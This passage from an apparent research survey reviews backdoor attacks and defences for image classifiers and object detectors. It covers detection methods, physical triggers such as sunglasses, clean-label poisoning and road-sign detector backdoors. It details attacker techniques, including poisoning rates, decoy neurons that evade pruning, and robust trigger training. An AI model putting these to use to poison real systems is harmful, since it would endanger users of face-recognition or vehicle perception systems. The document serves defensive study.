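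In tests on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class, each marked with a single pixel, a small X or a small L. Most of the backdoors worked on at least about 90% of triggered images. One round of removal often left no poisoned images. The retrained networks gave the attacker's label to triggered images at most 1.5 percentage points more often than a network trained without the poison, and their accuracy on clean images stayed at about 92% to 93%. The method missed the most poisoned images in the two attacks with the lowest success rates, leaving 57 of 250 where the backdoor worked 74.2% of the time and 24 of 250 where it worked 83.3% of the time. A network that has only partly learned a trigger presumably responds to it more weakly, which gives the method less to detect.

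To test whether a more varied class would hide the poison, Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and added mislabelled cars. The program removed all of those cars. The algorithm is still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, a 2025 paper, applies it to models that process computer code.

### Activation Clustering: splitting each class in two

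*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018; not the group that tested the sunglasses) looks for the same separation by clustering the network's activations. The paper argues that a network recognises a real speed-limit sign by the sign's own features, but calls a stop sign with a sticker a speed limit because it detects both the stop sign and the sticker. The activations should therefore differ even though the label is the same.

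Their program also starts by training a network on the suspect data. It records the activations of the last hidden layer, the one just before the output, and sorts them by label. It then compresses each image's activations to ten numbers, because distances become less informative when there are very many dimensions. Finally, it uses a standard algorithm called k-means to divide the images under each label into two groups with similar activations.

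This algorithm always produces two groups, even when every image is clean, so the defender has to work out whether either group is poisoned. The most reliable check was to leave one group out, train a new network on the rest and use it to classify the excluded images. Let $l$ be the number of excluded images that get the label they had in the training data, and $p$ the number that get the most common other label. The group is considered poisoned if $l/p$ is below 1. In one test on handwritten digits, the new network classified 90% of the excluded poisoned images correctly and gave only 1% the attacker's label, a ratio of about 0.01. For the same class without poison, the ratio was 15.18.

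Comparing the sizes of the groups takes less computation. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the algorithm usually split it 85 to 15, whereas no clean class split more unevenly than 70 to 30. Chen and colleagues also tried the silhouette score, which measures how much closer each point is to its own group than to the other. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33 and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11, so the ranges overlapped slightly.

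With 10% of the digits in each class poisoned, the program sorted poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for grouping the raw pixels. Accuracy was 100% on traffic signs, where the trigger was an image resembling a Post-it note, and on film reviews, where the trigger was the invented word "travelerthehorse". Combining several digits or several kinds of sign into one class made almost no difference.

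Chen and colleagues think the method works because the poisoned images still resemble their original class, which the network has to distinguish from the target class anyway. This explanation applies to dirty-label poisoning. If the labels are correct, a poisoned image labeled "frog" really shows a frog, so it has no other class to resemble.

The separability assumption can fail without any environmental trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested Spectral Signatures against poisoned images that had correct labels and no visible trigger. The researchers put 100 of these among 800 images, specified which class to examine, and let the detector flag 135 suspects. For most of the class pairs tested, it found none of the poisoned images, which the researchers attribute to the small separation between those images and the rest. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks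 and Possible Defences* (2021) similarly warns that faint triggers, such as a single altered pixel on CIFAR-10, may not produce separate groups.

Natural trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses that a model learns from ordinary data without an attacker, are another difficult case. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) calculated silhouette scores for sets of clean images and for sets that also contained images with such triggers. The scores overlapped too much to distinguish the two, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the sets with triggers.

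### STRIP: blending each input with other images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) needs only the model's output probabilities and a small collection of clean images, so a defender can use it without the training data or access to the model's weights. It blends copies of each incoming image with different clean images and runs the blends through the model. If a dog is blended with a cat, the probabilities should be spread across classes. If the dog has a yellow square that is still visible after blending, the model should keep outputting "frog".

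The program measures this uncertainty as entropy. For a blended image to which the model assigns probabilities $y_1,\dots,y_M$, the entropy is

$$H_n=-\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_i\log_2 y_i,$$

and the score of the original image is the average over its $N$ blends, $H=\frac1N\sum_n H_n$.

Take a model with only three classes, frog, dog and cat. Suppose that it gives a blend of a clean dog and a cat the probabilities $(0.2,\,0.5,\,0.3)$. The entropy is

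$$0.2\times2.32+0.5\times1+0.3\times1.74\approx1.49\text{ bits},$$

close to the maximum of 1.58 for three classes. If the dog has the trigger, the same blend might give $(0.97,\,0.02,\,0.01)$. The entropy is then

$$0.97\times0.04+0.02\times5.64+0.01\times6.64\approx0.22\text{ bits}.$$

If the trigger survives in every blend, the other blends will have similarly low values and so will the average.

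The score measures how uncertain the model is about each blend separately. Gao and colleagues describe it as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula does not compare predictions across blends. If a model predicted "cat" for one blend and "horse" for the next, both with complete confidence, the score would be low even though the predictions varied.

The right entropy threshold varies by model. Clean handwritten digits had an average entropy of 0.196 bits, against about 1 bit for clean CIFAR-10 images. The defender therefore runs STRIP on clean images first and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, such as 1%, falls below it. This needs no examples of the trigger. With that share set at 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits with a square trigger and none of the triggered images in the other four tests. Gao and colleagues' claim that it misses less than 1% is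 true of the average but not of the square-trigger test. On the traffic-sign model, ten blends were enough, and they added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that otherwise took just under 5.

Unlike Neural Cleanse, STRIP does not depend on the trigger being small. Gao and colleagues spread a faint Hello Kitty cartoon over the whole image, and every triggered image had lower entropy than any clean one, though the gap was tiny. When they made a smaller trigger 90% transparent and set the threshold to flag 0.5% of clean images, STRIP missed 0.1% of the triggered ones.

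STRIP depends on the trigger working on almost any input. In another test, Gao and colleagues built a backdoor that worked 98.2% of the time on seven CIFAR-10 classes and much less often on the rest. The entropies of triggered and clean images still differed somewhat, but the defender would have needed some triggered images to set the threshold. Gao and colleagues say STRIP is not effective against such backdoors.

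They also attacked their own method by adding randomly labeled blended images containing the trigger to the training data. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, and triggered images no longer had unusually low entropy. But the entropy of clean images rose above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. A defender who examined the clean images before setting a threshold would have noticed this increase.

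### Fine-Pruning: removing neurons that clean inputs don't use

Gu and colleagues found neurons in their traffic-sign network that fired only when the trigger was present. Removing such neurons should disable the backdoor, even if the defender doesn't know what the trigger is. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) developed this idea into a defence for someone who has the model's weights and some clean, labelled data.

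In Fine-Pruning, the defender runs clean data through the network and records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The defender then removes the neurons one by one, starting with the least active, and stops when accuracy on clean data drops by a set amount, such as four percentage points. The first neurons removed usually do nothing for either clean or triggered inputs. The next ones respond to the trigger but are inactive on clean inputs, so removing them sharply lowers the attack success rate. In the paper's experiments, this drop required removing between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. Finally, the defender fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data, which restores some of the lost accuracy.

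The Fine-Pruning paper tested its defense against three backdoors: a pair of sunglasses pasted onto faces, a noise pattern added to spoken digits, and a Post-it note on traffic signs. Fine-Pruning reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 2% for speech, and from 99% to 29% for traffic signs. The traffic-sign result counts any wrong answer as a success, which makes the attacker's task easier. Accuracy on clean data fell by at most 0.2 percentage points.

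Fine-tuning alone was much less effective against two of the three attacks, leaving success rates of 44% for speech and 92% for traffic signs. Training changes a neuron's weights only if some input activates the neuron, so fine-tuning on clean data leaves the neurons behind a backdoor unchanged if clean data never activate them.

Liu and colleagues then showed how an attacker could get around pruning. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its inactive neurons and trains the backdoor into those that remain. Before delivering the network, the attacker puts the removed neurons back as decoys, adjusted so that they stay inactive. A defender who prunes the network will remove the decoys first. In the face model, pruning disabled the backdoor only after accuracy on clean images had fallen below 23%. But because clean inputs activated the same neurons as the backdoor, fine-tuning could change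 those neurons. Pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0% for faces and speech and to 37% for traffic signs.

The defence has drawbacks even when there is no backdoor, because the defender has to alter every model. Wang and colleagues also report that the accuracy of their own traffic-sign model dropped rapidly when they applied the defence to it.

### What the assumptions predict

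None of these methods checks where a trigger came from. A photograph of someone wearing real sunglasses reaches the model as pixels, just like a photograph with sunglasses edited in, so a trigger's physical origin can affect detection only by changing the data, the activations or the model's answers. The detectors' assumptions suggest what those changes would be.

Large triggers are the obvious problem for Neural Cleanse, and whether a trigger looks natural to people should make no difference. Real objects used as triggers might also be harder to detect because their appearance varies. No edit to the image could reproduce a trigger such as batch size.

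A large trigger should be less of a problem for Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, and might even help them, since the 2017 experiments with glasses suggested that networks learn larger triggers more easily. A natural-looking trigger could be harder for them if it resembles differences that already exist within a class. If some of the clean photographs of a person show them in glasses, k-means may put the poisoned photographs in the same cluster as those. Both methods also need the poisoned training examples, which an attacker who controls the training can withhold.

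STRIP can detect a trigger only if it still works after the image is blended with another. Dark sunglasses probably would, but blending an image taken in slightly warm light with one taken in ordinary light would weaken the warmth. A digital warp or a weak colour filter could fail for the same reason. If the trigger is batch size, running the extra blended copies could itself switch the backdoor on or off.

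Pruning should be less effective against a natural-looking trigger that activates the same neurons as ordinary objects. A defender whose clean data include people in glasses, for example, will probably keep the neurons that detect glasses. But if those photographs are labelled with the correct names, fine-tuning on them should teach the network not to treat glasses as a trigger.

The predictions in the table's last column are inferences from how each method works. Experiments can test them by changing one property at a time, for example by comparing real sunglasses with a digital copy of the same size and appearance. The experiments with worn objects in the next section provide some of the evidence. Newer detectors drop some of the standard detectors' assumptions.

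| Method | Main assumption | Property predicted to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A small, fixed edit to the image is enough to activate the backdoor | Extent; also origin, if the trigger leaves the input unchanged or varies greatly between photographs |
| Spectral Signatures | Poisoned examples lie far from clean ones in the network's activations, compared with the spread within each group | Naturalness, if the trigger resembles ordinary variation within the class |
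| Activation Clustering | Poisoned and clean examples under one label form two distinct groups | Naturalness, for the same reason |
| STRIP | The trigger works on almost any input and still dominates after blending | Naturalness, if the trigger is subtle enough for blending to dilute it; extent alone should not |
| Fine-Pruning | The backdoor uses neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, or that fine-tuning on clean data can correct | Naturalness, for the pruning step; fine-tuning may compensate |

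## Everyday objects as triggers in photographs

Gu and colleagues tested one real stop sign, and Chen and colleagues photographed five friends. Wenger and colleagues took 3,205 photographs, enough to measure how reliably different objects work as triggers. They also tested four standard detectors on the backdoored models, and all did badly.

### Seven objects on ten faces

Ten volunteers posed indoors and outdoors for a phone camera. They wore no trigger in 535 of the pictures. In the other 2,670, they wore one of seven shop-bought objects as a trigger: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, a temporary tattoo in outline, a filled-in tattoo, white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings.

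This is too little data to train a face-recognition network from scratch, so Wenger and colleagues used transfer learning. They took networks already trained on large collections of faces, replaced the output layer and retrained only the last two layers. They did this with three common designs, VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet. For each object, they made each of the ten volunteers the target in turn and averaged the results. Their main experiments used a poisoning rate of 25%.

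In VGG16, every object except the earrings produced the target's name at least 98% of the time. In the other two networks the figure was between 94% and 100%, apart from white tape in DenseNet, at 81%. Wenger and colleagues also used software to paste a square into the photographs. This digital patch succeeded 91%, 98% and 100% of the time in the three networks, so the real objects were about as reliable.

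The paper describes the effect on clean accuracy as negligible. That is fair for VGG16, but in the other two networks the dots and both tattoos lowered accuracy from 99% or 100% to between 90% and 93%. A developer who knew how accurate a clean model should be might have noticed the drop.

Wenger and colleagues also tested the triggers in photographs degraded by blurring, compression and noise. The bandana and sunglasses kept working even when the degradation made the network misidentify ordinary faces, but some of the smaller objects became less effective about as fast as the network became less accurate. In video clips filmed in a new setting, the bandana worked 95% of the time. In a small test on nine kinds of household object, a smiley sticker worked as a trigger more than 90% of the time once a tenth of the training data was poisoned.

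An attacker may not be able to poison pictures of everybody. To test whether the attack still works in that case, the researchers combined their ten volunteers with 65 public figures and poisoned only pictures of the volunteers, labeling them as one of the public figures. The sunglasses, bandana and tattoos still worked at least 97% of the time, the dots 85% and the tape 68%. In a few tests with up to 500 people, the sunglasses and bandana stayed above 95%.

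### Why earrings failed

The earrings succeeded only 58% to 85% of the time. Wenger and colleagues suspected that the earrings' position was the reason. Their heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to the network's answer showed that it relied mainly on the face itself, even when the person wore the earrings. Size was probably not the reason, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well.

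The researchers then moved the objects with image-editing software and trained new models. Moving the earrings to the middle of the face raised the attack success rate on VGG16 from 69% to 99%. Moving the bandana to the neck lowered it from 98% to 72%, and moving the sunglasses there lowered it from 99% to 81%.

The other networks complicate this account. With the sunglasses at the neck, DenseNet gave the target's name for every triggered photograph, but its clean accuracy was only 82%. With the bandana there, the attack succeeded 95% of the time and clean accuracy was 64%. Wenger and colleagues think that a network that makes little use of the object instead links the target's name to the faces in the poisoned photographs, and so gives that name to the same people when they aren't wearing the object. Part of the high success rate would then come from a badly trained model rather than from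 the trigger.

The trigger's position might matter less if the victim retrained the whole network. Here the earlier layers stayed fixed, so the last two could use only the features those layers already extracted from faces.

### What four detectors found

Wenger and colleagues tested the detectors on models backdoored with the six objects that worked, again at a 25% poisoning rate. The table gives the share of models that Neural Cleanse flagged and the share of poisoned or triggered photographs that each of the other methods found.

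| Object | Attack success, three networks | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 96–100% | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 94–100% | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 95–99% | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 95–99% | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 81–98% | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 98–99% | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

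Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small, fixed edit that activates the backdoor, often gave these models scores well below its cut-off of 2. Wenger and colleagues offer no explanation specific to this method. Object size alone doesn't explain the pattern. The bandana escaped detection in every model, which fits the method's known weakness against large triggers, but so did both small tattoos. Neural Cleanse did best on the dots and the tape, perhaps because a fixed edit can imitate plain patches of colour more easily than it can imitate a tattoo. This is a guess based on six objects and only ten target labels.

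The researchers set STRIP's threshold to flag 5% of clean photographs. They explain that artificial patterns with intense colours remain visible when STRIP blends two photographs, whereas real objects tend to fade into the other picture. The outline tattoo, which has little ink, was the hardest to catch. STRIP also missed 59% of the photographs with dark sunglasses, although these might have been expected to stay visible after blending.

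Spectral Signatures found just over 40% of the poisoned photographs for every object. When the researchers deleted the photographs it flagged and retrained the network, the attack success rate fell by less than 2%.

Activation Clustering had a false positive rate of 58% to 74%, and was more likely to flag a clean photograph than a poisoned one. Wenger and colleagues argue that its separability assumption failed. A face-recognition network may already represent sunglasses and scarves, so a photograph with one of these triggers would activate many of the same neurons as a photograph without it. A digital pattern new to the network would stand out more.

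To support this, they compared the neurons' activity for clean and triggered photographs. A correlation of 1 would mean the two patterns rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. They found correlations between 0.33 and 0.86, which they considered high.

The figures are weaker evidence than they seem. According to the paper's supplement, all of them come from one VGG16 model with a sunglasses backdoor. Dots and tattoos were not triggers in that model, so their high correlations, up to 0.86, show only that objects the network wasn't trained to treat as triggers changed its activity little. The sunglasses had the lowest correlations, 0.60 in the last convolutional layer and 0.33 in the last fully connected one, so the real trigger changed the network's activity more than any other object did. A high correlation also doesn't rule out separate clusters, because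 two groups of photographs can share most of their activity and still differ consistently in a few neurons. Without the same measurement for a digital trigger, it's hard to know whether 0.33 is high.

### How much of the failure is due to the objects

Wenger and colleagues used the digital square only to measure attack success and didn't run the detectors on it. The claim that real objects are harder to detect therefore depends on comparing their results with earlier ones on handwritten digits, road signs and other data. The earlier experiments also used different networks, training methods and amounts of poison.

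The amount of poison could matter a great deal. A rate of 25% refers to the whole training set, but every poisoned photograph goes under a single name. With $K$ people who have equally many clean photographs, and a poisoning rate $\rho$, the poisoned share of the target's photographs is

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho+(1-\rho)/K}=\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.075}\approx77\%.$$

In this experiment, the training set had about 43 clean photographs and about 143 poisoned ones under the target's name. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering are both designed to find a poisoned minority. When most of the photographs are poisoned, the average of all the photographs lies closer to the poisoned group, and Spectral Signatures gives its highest scores to the clean ones. Activation Clustering can treat the smaller of its two groups as suspicious. Here that would be the clean group, which would explain why the method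 flagged so many clean photographs. This explanation is uncertain because the paper doesn't report which of the method's rules the software applied. A digital square added to the same share of the photographs could well have caused the same problem.

Retraining only the last two layers may also have hidden the poison, because frozen layers can't strengthen their response to any trigger.

Neural Cleanse and STRIP don't examine the training data, so a poisoned majority can't mislead them directly. Their failures are better evidence that the objects themselves made the attacks hard to detect, though the tests lacked a digital control and used only ten faces. All four detectors date from 2018 or 2019. The researchers left out Fine-Pruning because it needs clean data that the developer has kept for fine-tuning, which didn't fit the attack they assumed.

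### Triggers already present in public photographs

Taking thousands of photographs of people in sunglasses is slow. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, looked for objects that already appear beside many others in two public collections, ImageNet and Open Images. If enough pictures of guitars, horses and umbrellas also show someone in jeans, an attacker can make jeans the trigger by relabeling those pictures with the target class, without taking or editing any photographs.

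To find such objects, the researchers turned each collection into a graph. Every kind of object is a point, and a line joins two kinds that appear in the same picture, weighted by the number of pictures they share. A good trigger has strong links to many other objects. The classes to be poisoned should have few links to each other, or the network may associate the target label with one of them instead of the trigger. The program therefore discards weak links and searches for a large set of the trigger's neighbours with no remaining links between them.

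The search found many candidate triggers, including jeans, chairs, wheels, doormats and chain-link fences. Chain-link fences could be triggers in pictures of tigers, cougars and baseball players, and doormats in pictures of many dog breeds.

These backdoors worked less well than the ones on faces. The researchers retrained the last three layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet, using ten classes and a poisoning rate of 20%. Averaged over three triggers from Open Images, the models gave the target label to 68% of triggered pictures, and their clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% without a backdoor. When the researchers did not require the poisoned classes to be unconnected, the attack success rate fell to 63% and clean accuracy to 58%. Jeans and chairs look different in every photograph and may be partly out of view, so they are much less uniform than sunglasses in the middle of a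 face.

According to the paper's abstract, physical backdoors resist all defences aimed at digital triggers, but the experiments cover only the same four detectors as before. On six of these datasets, Neural Cleanse flagged the right label in 16% of models, Activation Clustering found 9.7% of the poisoned pictures, and STRIP caught 4.0%. If the researchers kept the earlier threshold, which flags 5% of clean inputs, STRIP did no better than chance. The low detection rates may be partly due to unreliable backdoors, since these triggers often failed to change the model's answer even without blending.

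Spectral Signatures did better, finding 65% of the poisoned pictures, but removing the pictures it flagged and retraining lowered the attack success rate by only 4%. The high poisoning rate helps to explain why. If a fifth of the data is poisoned and a filter misses 35% of that, the remaining poisoned pictures equal 7% of the original dataset, far more than many successful attacks have needed. If the classes are equal in size, the same formula as before gives a poisoned share of about 71% under the target label. There was no digital control here either.

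### A trigger that never appears in the training data

In both studies, the poisoned photographs show the trigger and have the wrong label, so someone checking the data could find a folder of different people in the same bandana, all under one name. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, AAAI 2026) describes an attack that removes both clues. The attacker makes faint changes to correctly labelled pictures of the target that don't show the trigger object. Later, when a particular person puts on the sunglasses, the network identifies that person as the target. The paper's example is an employee who wants to be taken for the company's chief executive.

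The attacker starts with photographs of that employee in the sunglasses. If these were in the training data under the chief executive's name, they would push the network's weights in a certain direction. The attacker wants the altered pictures of the chief executive to push the weights in the same direction. In the most effective version, called gradient matching, a program adjusts the pixels to minimise

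$$1-\frac{g_{\text{altered}}\cdot g_{\text{trigger}}}{\|g_{\text{altered}}\|\,\|g_{\text{trigger}}\|}.$$

Here $g_{\text{altered}}$ is the gradient for the altered pictures, and $g_{\text{trigger}}$ is the gradient for the mislabelled photographs with the sunglasses. Each gradient gives the direction of the push, and the value is 0 when the two directions are the same. In the main tests, no pixel changed by more than 16 of its 255 brightness levels. The best changes depend on the network's current weights, so the program periodically retrains its own copies of the network and continues from there. Another version matches the average activations of the two sets of pictures instead of the gradients.

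Dao and colleagues took almost 10,000 photographs of ten volunteers with seven objects and combined the volunteers' clean pictures with pictures of 90 public figures. They also photographed cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book and added these photographs to a set of pictures of 45 other mammals. They altered at most 30 pictures for each attack, less than 0.3% of the training data.

They compared gradient matching with two simpler attacks that used poisoned pictures with the wrong label. One used photographs of the real object, and the other used pictures with a digital copy of the object pasted in. Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate when the victim retrained only the output layer, followed by the rate when the victim retrained the whole network. All the test photographs show the real object.

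| Object | Real object, wrong label | Pasted object, wrong label | Gradient matching, correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 99.3% / 99.5% | 72.7% / 17.3% | 95.2% / 99.1% |
| Fake beard | 99.7% / 100% | 85.7% / 59.5% | 99.3% / 100% |
| Tennis ball | 89.9% / 73.0% | 72.6% / 26.6% | 95.1% / 75.3% |
| Phone | 77.9% / 56.4% | 35.0% / 1.2% | 87.1% / 61.5% |

These results show that real sunglasses can work as a trigger at a very low poisoning rate, even when the victim retrains every layer. This resolves one doubt about the earlier study of faces. But the attacks are easier in one respect, because the trigger only has to work for one chosen person or for cats.

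Dao and colleagues' results for pasted objects seem to contradict those of Wenger and colleagues, who pasted sunglasses and bandanas into training photographs and found that people wearing the real objects activated the backdoor about as often as pasted copies did. That would mean an attacker doesn't need to photograph people wearing the objects. In 2017, however, Chen and colleagues had found that pasted glasses were insufficient on their own. The amount of poison and the training method may explain the disagreement. Wenger and colleagues tried poisoning rates of up to 40% and retrained only the last layers, whereas Dao and colleagues used a few dozen pictures, and their pasted objects did far worse when they retrained the whole network. Dao and colleagues suggest that the network memorises the fixed image of the object and fails to recognise the real one when its size, position or lighting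 differs.

Gradient matching has its own limits. Dao and colleagues tested it on all their photographs of the trigger, including the half they had used to design the poison, so some of the measured success comes from photographs the attacker already had. The attacker must also know the victim's type of network. Poison designed on one type worked on 81.5% of tennis-ball pictures when the victim used the same type, but on less than 1% when the victim used any of three others. Designing it on all four types at once raised the rate to at least 87% on three, but only to 37% on the fourth.

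Dao and colleagues also tested 15 defences and reported that the attack withstood most of them. Spectral Signatures and a related filter removed some of the poisoned pictures, often along with many clean ones. One method that repairs the model after training worked well.

In this test, the poisoned training pictures contained faint digital changes but no sunglasses or tennis balls. The filters had to detect those changes, so the trigger's physical origin can't explain their mistakes. That origin matters only to a defender who examines the finished model or its live inputs.

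### Accidental activation

A yellow square in exactly the right corner of an image is unlikely to occur by chance, but people wear hats and sunglasses every day. A backdoor that tolerates different lighting and poses may also respond to objects that resemble its trigger. To test this, Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers with 26 common accessories, including scarves, masks, headbands and jewellery, and checked whether these activated the bandana and sunglasses backdoors.

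More than half of the accessories activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and hats and headbands were especially likely to do so. A developer who tested such a model on people in ordinary clothes would soon become suspicious, even without a detector, because the model would identify many of them as the same person.

The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The 26 accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. This was because three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs, so the network had learned that glasses alone don't indicate the target. When the researchers trained new models without these three people, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time, and the average for the other accessories rose above 50%.

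An attacker can reduce accidental activations by adding correctly labelled photographs of similar objects to the training data. When Wenger and colleagues added photographs of the volunteers in five other bandanas, accidental activations became much less common but did not disappear. The attacker then has to supply more photographs and choose an object that is unusual enough not to turn up by chance but ordinary enough not to attract attention.

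*Natural Backdoor Datasets* excluded hands, eyes and other human features as triggers because they could easily appear in a picture by accident. It kept jeans and chairs, although these are common too. Objects that the attacker didn't choose can also set off clean-label physical attacks, and so can images from classes that the attacker didn't mean to affect.

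## Triggers in road scenes and object detection

A camera on a moving car records the same stop sign at many sizes and angles, in sunlight and in rain, so a backdoor is of little use if its trigger has to look exactly as it did in training. Gu and colleagues photographed only one stop sign, so their work does not establish how much variation a backdoor can tolerate.

### When the trigger moves

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, measured how closely a trigger at test time has to match the one used in training. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3-pixel trigger in the bottom right corner. The attack always worked when the trigger was in that corner, but moving it by two or three pixels cut the success rate to below 50%. Darkening the trigger's grey pixels also weakened the attack sharply, while brightening them had little effect.

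A defender can use this weakness without knowing the trigger. Li and colleagues mirrored each picture before classifying it, or shrank it by four pixels and added a border at random. Either change cut the attack's success rate to below 2%. Shrinking lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points, and mirroring lowered it by less than 1. However, mirroring failed against another attack whose trigger was symmetrical.

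The attacker can respond by varying the poisoned pictures during training. In the joint loss from the first section, this replaces each triggered picture $x'_j$ with randomly changed versions of it:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} l(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\sum_{j=1}^{m} l\big(\theta,R_\phi(x'_j),y_t\big)$$

Here $R_\phi$ mirrors, shrinks and shifts a picture, $\phi$ holds the random settings, and $\mathbb{E}_\phi$ is the average over them. Computing this average would take too long, so the program draws one new setting each time it uses a picture. The network can no longer lower its loss by learning the trigger in only one position. After this training, the small square worked 100% of the time, whether or not the defender mirrored or shrank the pictures.

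Li and colleagues then printed some triggered pictures and photographed the prints from near and far. The ordinary backdoor failed on these photographs, but the one trained with variation worked on all of them. The test was small, and it was fairly easy because the trigger was part of a flat print rather than an object in a scene.

Training on varied pictures might make a backdoor easier to detect, because a backdoor that responds to its trigger in many positions gives Neural Cleanse more edits to find. Li and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse only to the ordinary backdoors, so their results don't show whether this happens.

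Mirroring and shifting don't imitate distance or weather very well. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (Qian, Ji and colleagues, 2023) therefore scales the trigger to the size of the object it is on, since distant objects look smaller. It also calculates the disturbances most likely to hide the trigger and trains the network to respond to the trigger despite them.

### What a backdoor can do to an object detector

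A classifier assigns one label to the whole image, while an object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "stop sign", and a confidence score. A backdoor can make the detector miss an object, report one that isn't there, or assign an object the wrong class.

This also makes an attack's success harder to measure. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) point out in *BadDet+* that an object detector can return two boxes for one sign, one with the attacker's class and one with the correct class. Earlier researchers counted this as a successful attack. On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, an older attack called BadDet produced the attacker's class 99% of the time, but the networks still reported the true class for 45% to 76% of the objects. A car's response to both answers would depend on the rest of its software.

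Dunnett and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the training, and add a penalty to the loss. It applies to every predicted box that overlaps a triggered object closely enough:

$$-\log\big[1-\sigma(z-\tau)\big]=\log\big(1+e^{\,z-\tau}\big)$$

Here $z$ is the network's raw score for the object's true class, $\tau$ is a threshold and $\sigma$ is a function that converts a score into a number between 0 and 1. The penalty is about 0.02 when the score is 4 below the threshold and about 4.02 when it is 4 above. This trains the network to stop recognising the object when the trigger is present. The network learns the new class if the attacker has relabelled the object, or learns to treat the object as background if the attacker has deleted its box.

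On COCO, this attack made the detector miss 97% to 98% of objects when a blue square was pasted onto each one. When the aim was to change the class, the detector still reported the true class for at most 3% of objects. The older attacks, which only poison data, remained unreliable even when Dunnett and colleagues raised the poisoning rate to the maximum. Object detectors therefore seem harder to backdoor through data alone than the classifiers in earlier sections, some of which needed only a few dozen poisoned pictures.

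### A mug anywhere in the picture

In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied how position and size affect triggers in DETR, a transformer-based object detector. They trained it with a patch in the top left corner and tested the patch at 144 positions across the image, where the average success rate was about 4%. A patch 50 pixels wide worked 87% of the time at its original size, about 70% when they doubled its width and less than 10% when they shrank it to 10 pixels. An object in a road scene shrinks that much when it is five times as far away.

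The full attack used photographs of a mug taken from several sides. Each poisoned training picture showed the mug at a random angle, size and position. On COCO, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on average across positions, compared with 21% for a patch trained in one corner. When the trigger was in that corner, both succeeded 94% of the time. These averages cover six goals. The easiest was adding false objects of a chosen class, which succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and the hardest was changing objects' classes, which succeeded about 80% of the time. The attacker has to control the training and poison a large share of the pictures, 30% to change classes and 70% to make objects vanish.

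The mug was a real object, but Liu and colleagues pasted its image into both the training and test pictures. In their tests, the backdoor tolerated changes in the mug's size, position and viewing angle, but the results don't show what happens when a mug stands in a real scene with its own shadows and reflections. The main experiments also included no backdoor detectors.

### Real traffic signs

Dunnett and colleagues did test their attack on physical triggers. They trained four object detectors on pictures of traffic signs with blue squares added by software. They then tested the detectors on similar edited pictures and on another group's photographs of real signs with physical triggers. The table gives their results for triggers in fixed positions.

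| Object detector | Sign vanishes, pasted trigger | Sign vanishes, real trigger | Attacker's class appears, pasted trigger | Attacker's class appears, real trigger | True class also reported, real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 94% | 60% | 96% | 85% | 44% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95% | 62% | 98% | 90% | 27% |
| DINO | 98% | 85% | 96% | 82% | 19% |
| YOLOv5 | 93% | 66% | 92% | 68% | 31% |

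(The last column comes from the attack that changes a sign's class.)

The real triggers worked less well for every network and both goals. Some of the drop may come from unfamiliar scenes, because the two sets of pictures differ in more than the trigger. Missed signs are a less likely explanation, at least for Faster R-CNN, which missed only 0.5% of the same real signs after one of the older attacks.

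Varying the trigger's position during training made little difference here, although it had worked well for Li and colleagues. It raised the vanishing rate on real signs by 1 to 3 points for three networks and lowered it by 8 points for DINO. Colour and lighting could plausibly explain the remaining gap, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

Dunnett and colleagues tried to repair the backdoored networks by fine-tuning them on 50 or 100 clean pictures. In most cases, the vanishing attack still worked more than 40% of the time. They left out pruning and methods that look for triggers in live inputs, partly because defences made for classifiers need a lot of adaptation to work on object detectors. Neural Cleanse, for example, needs a target label, and an attack that makes a sign vanish has no ordinary one. This problem would arise whether the trigger was a square pasted into the picture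 or a real square in the scene.

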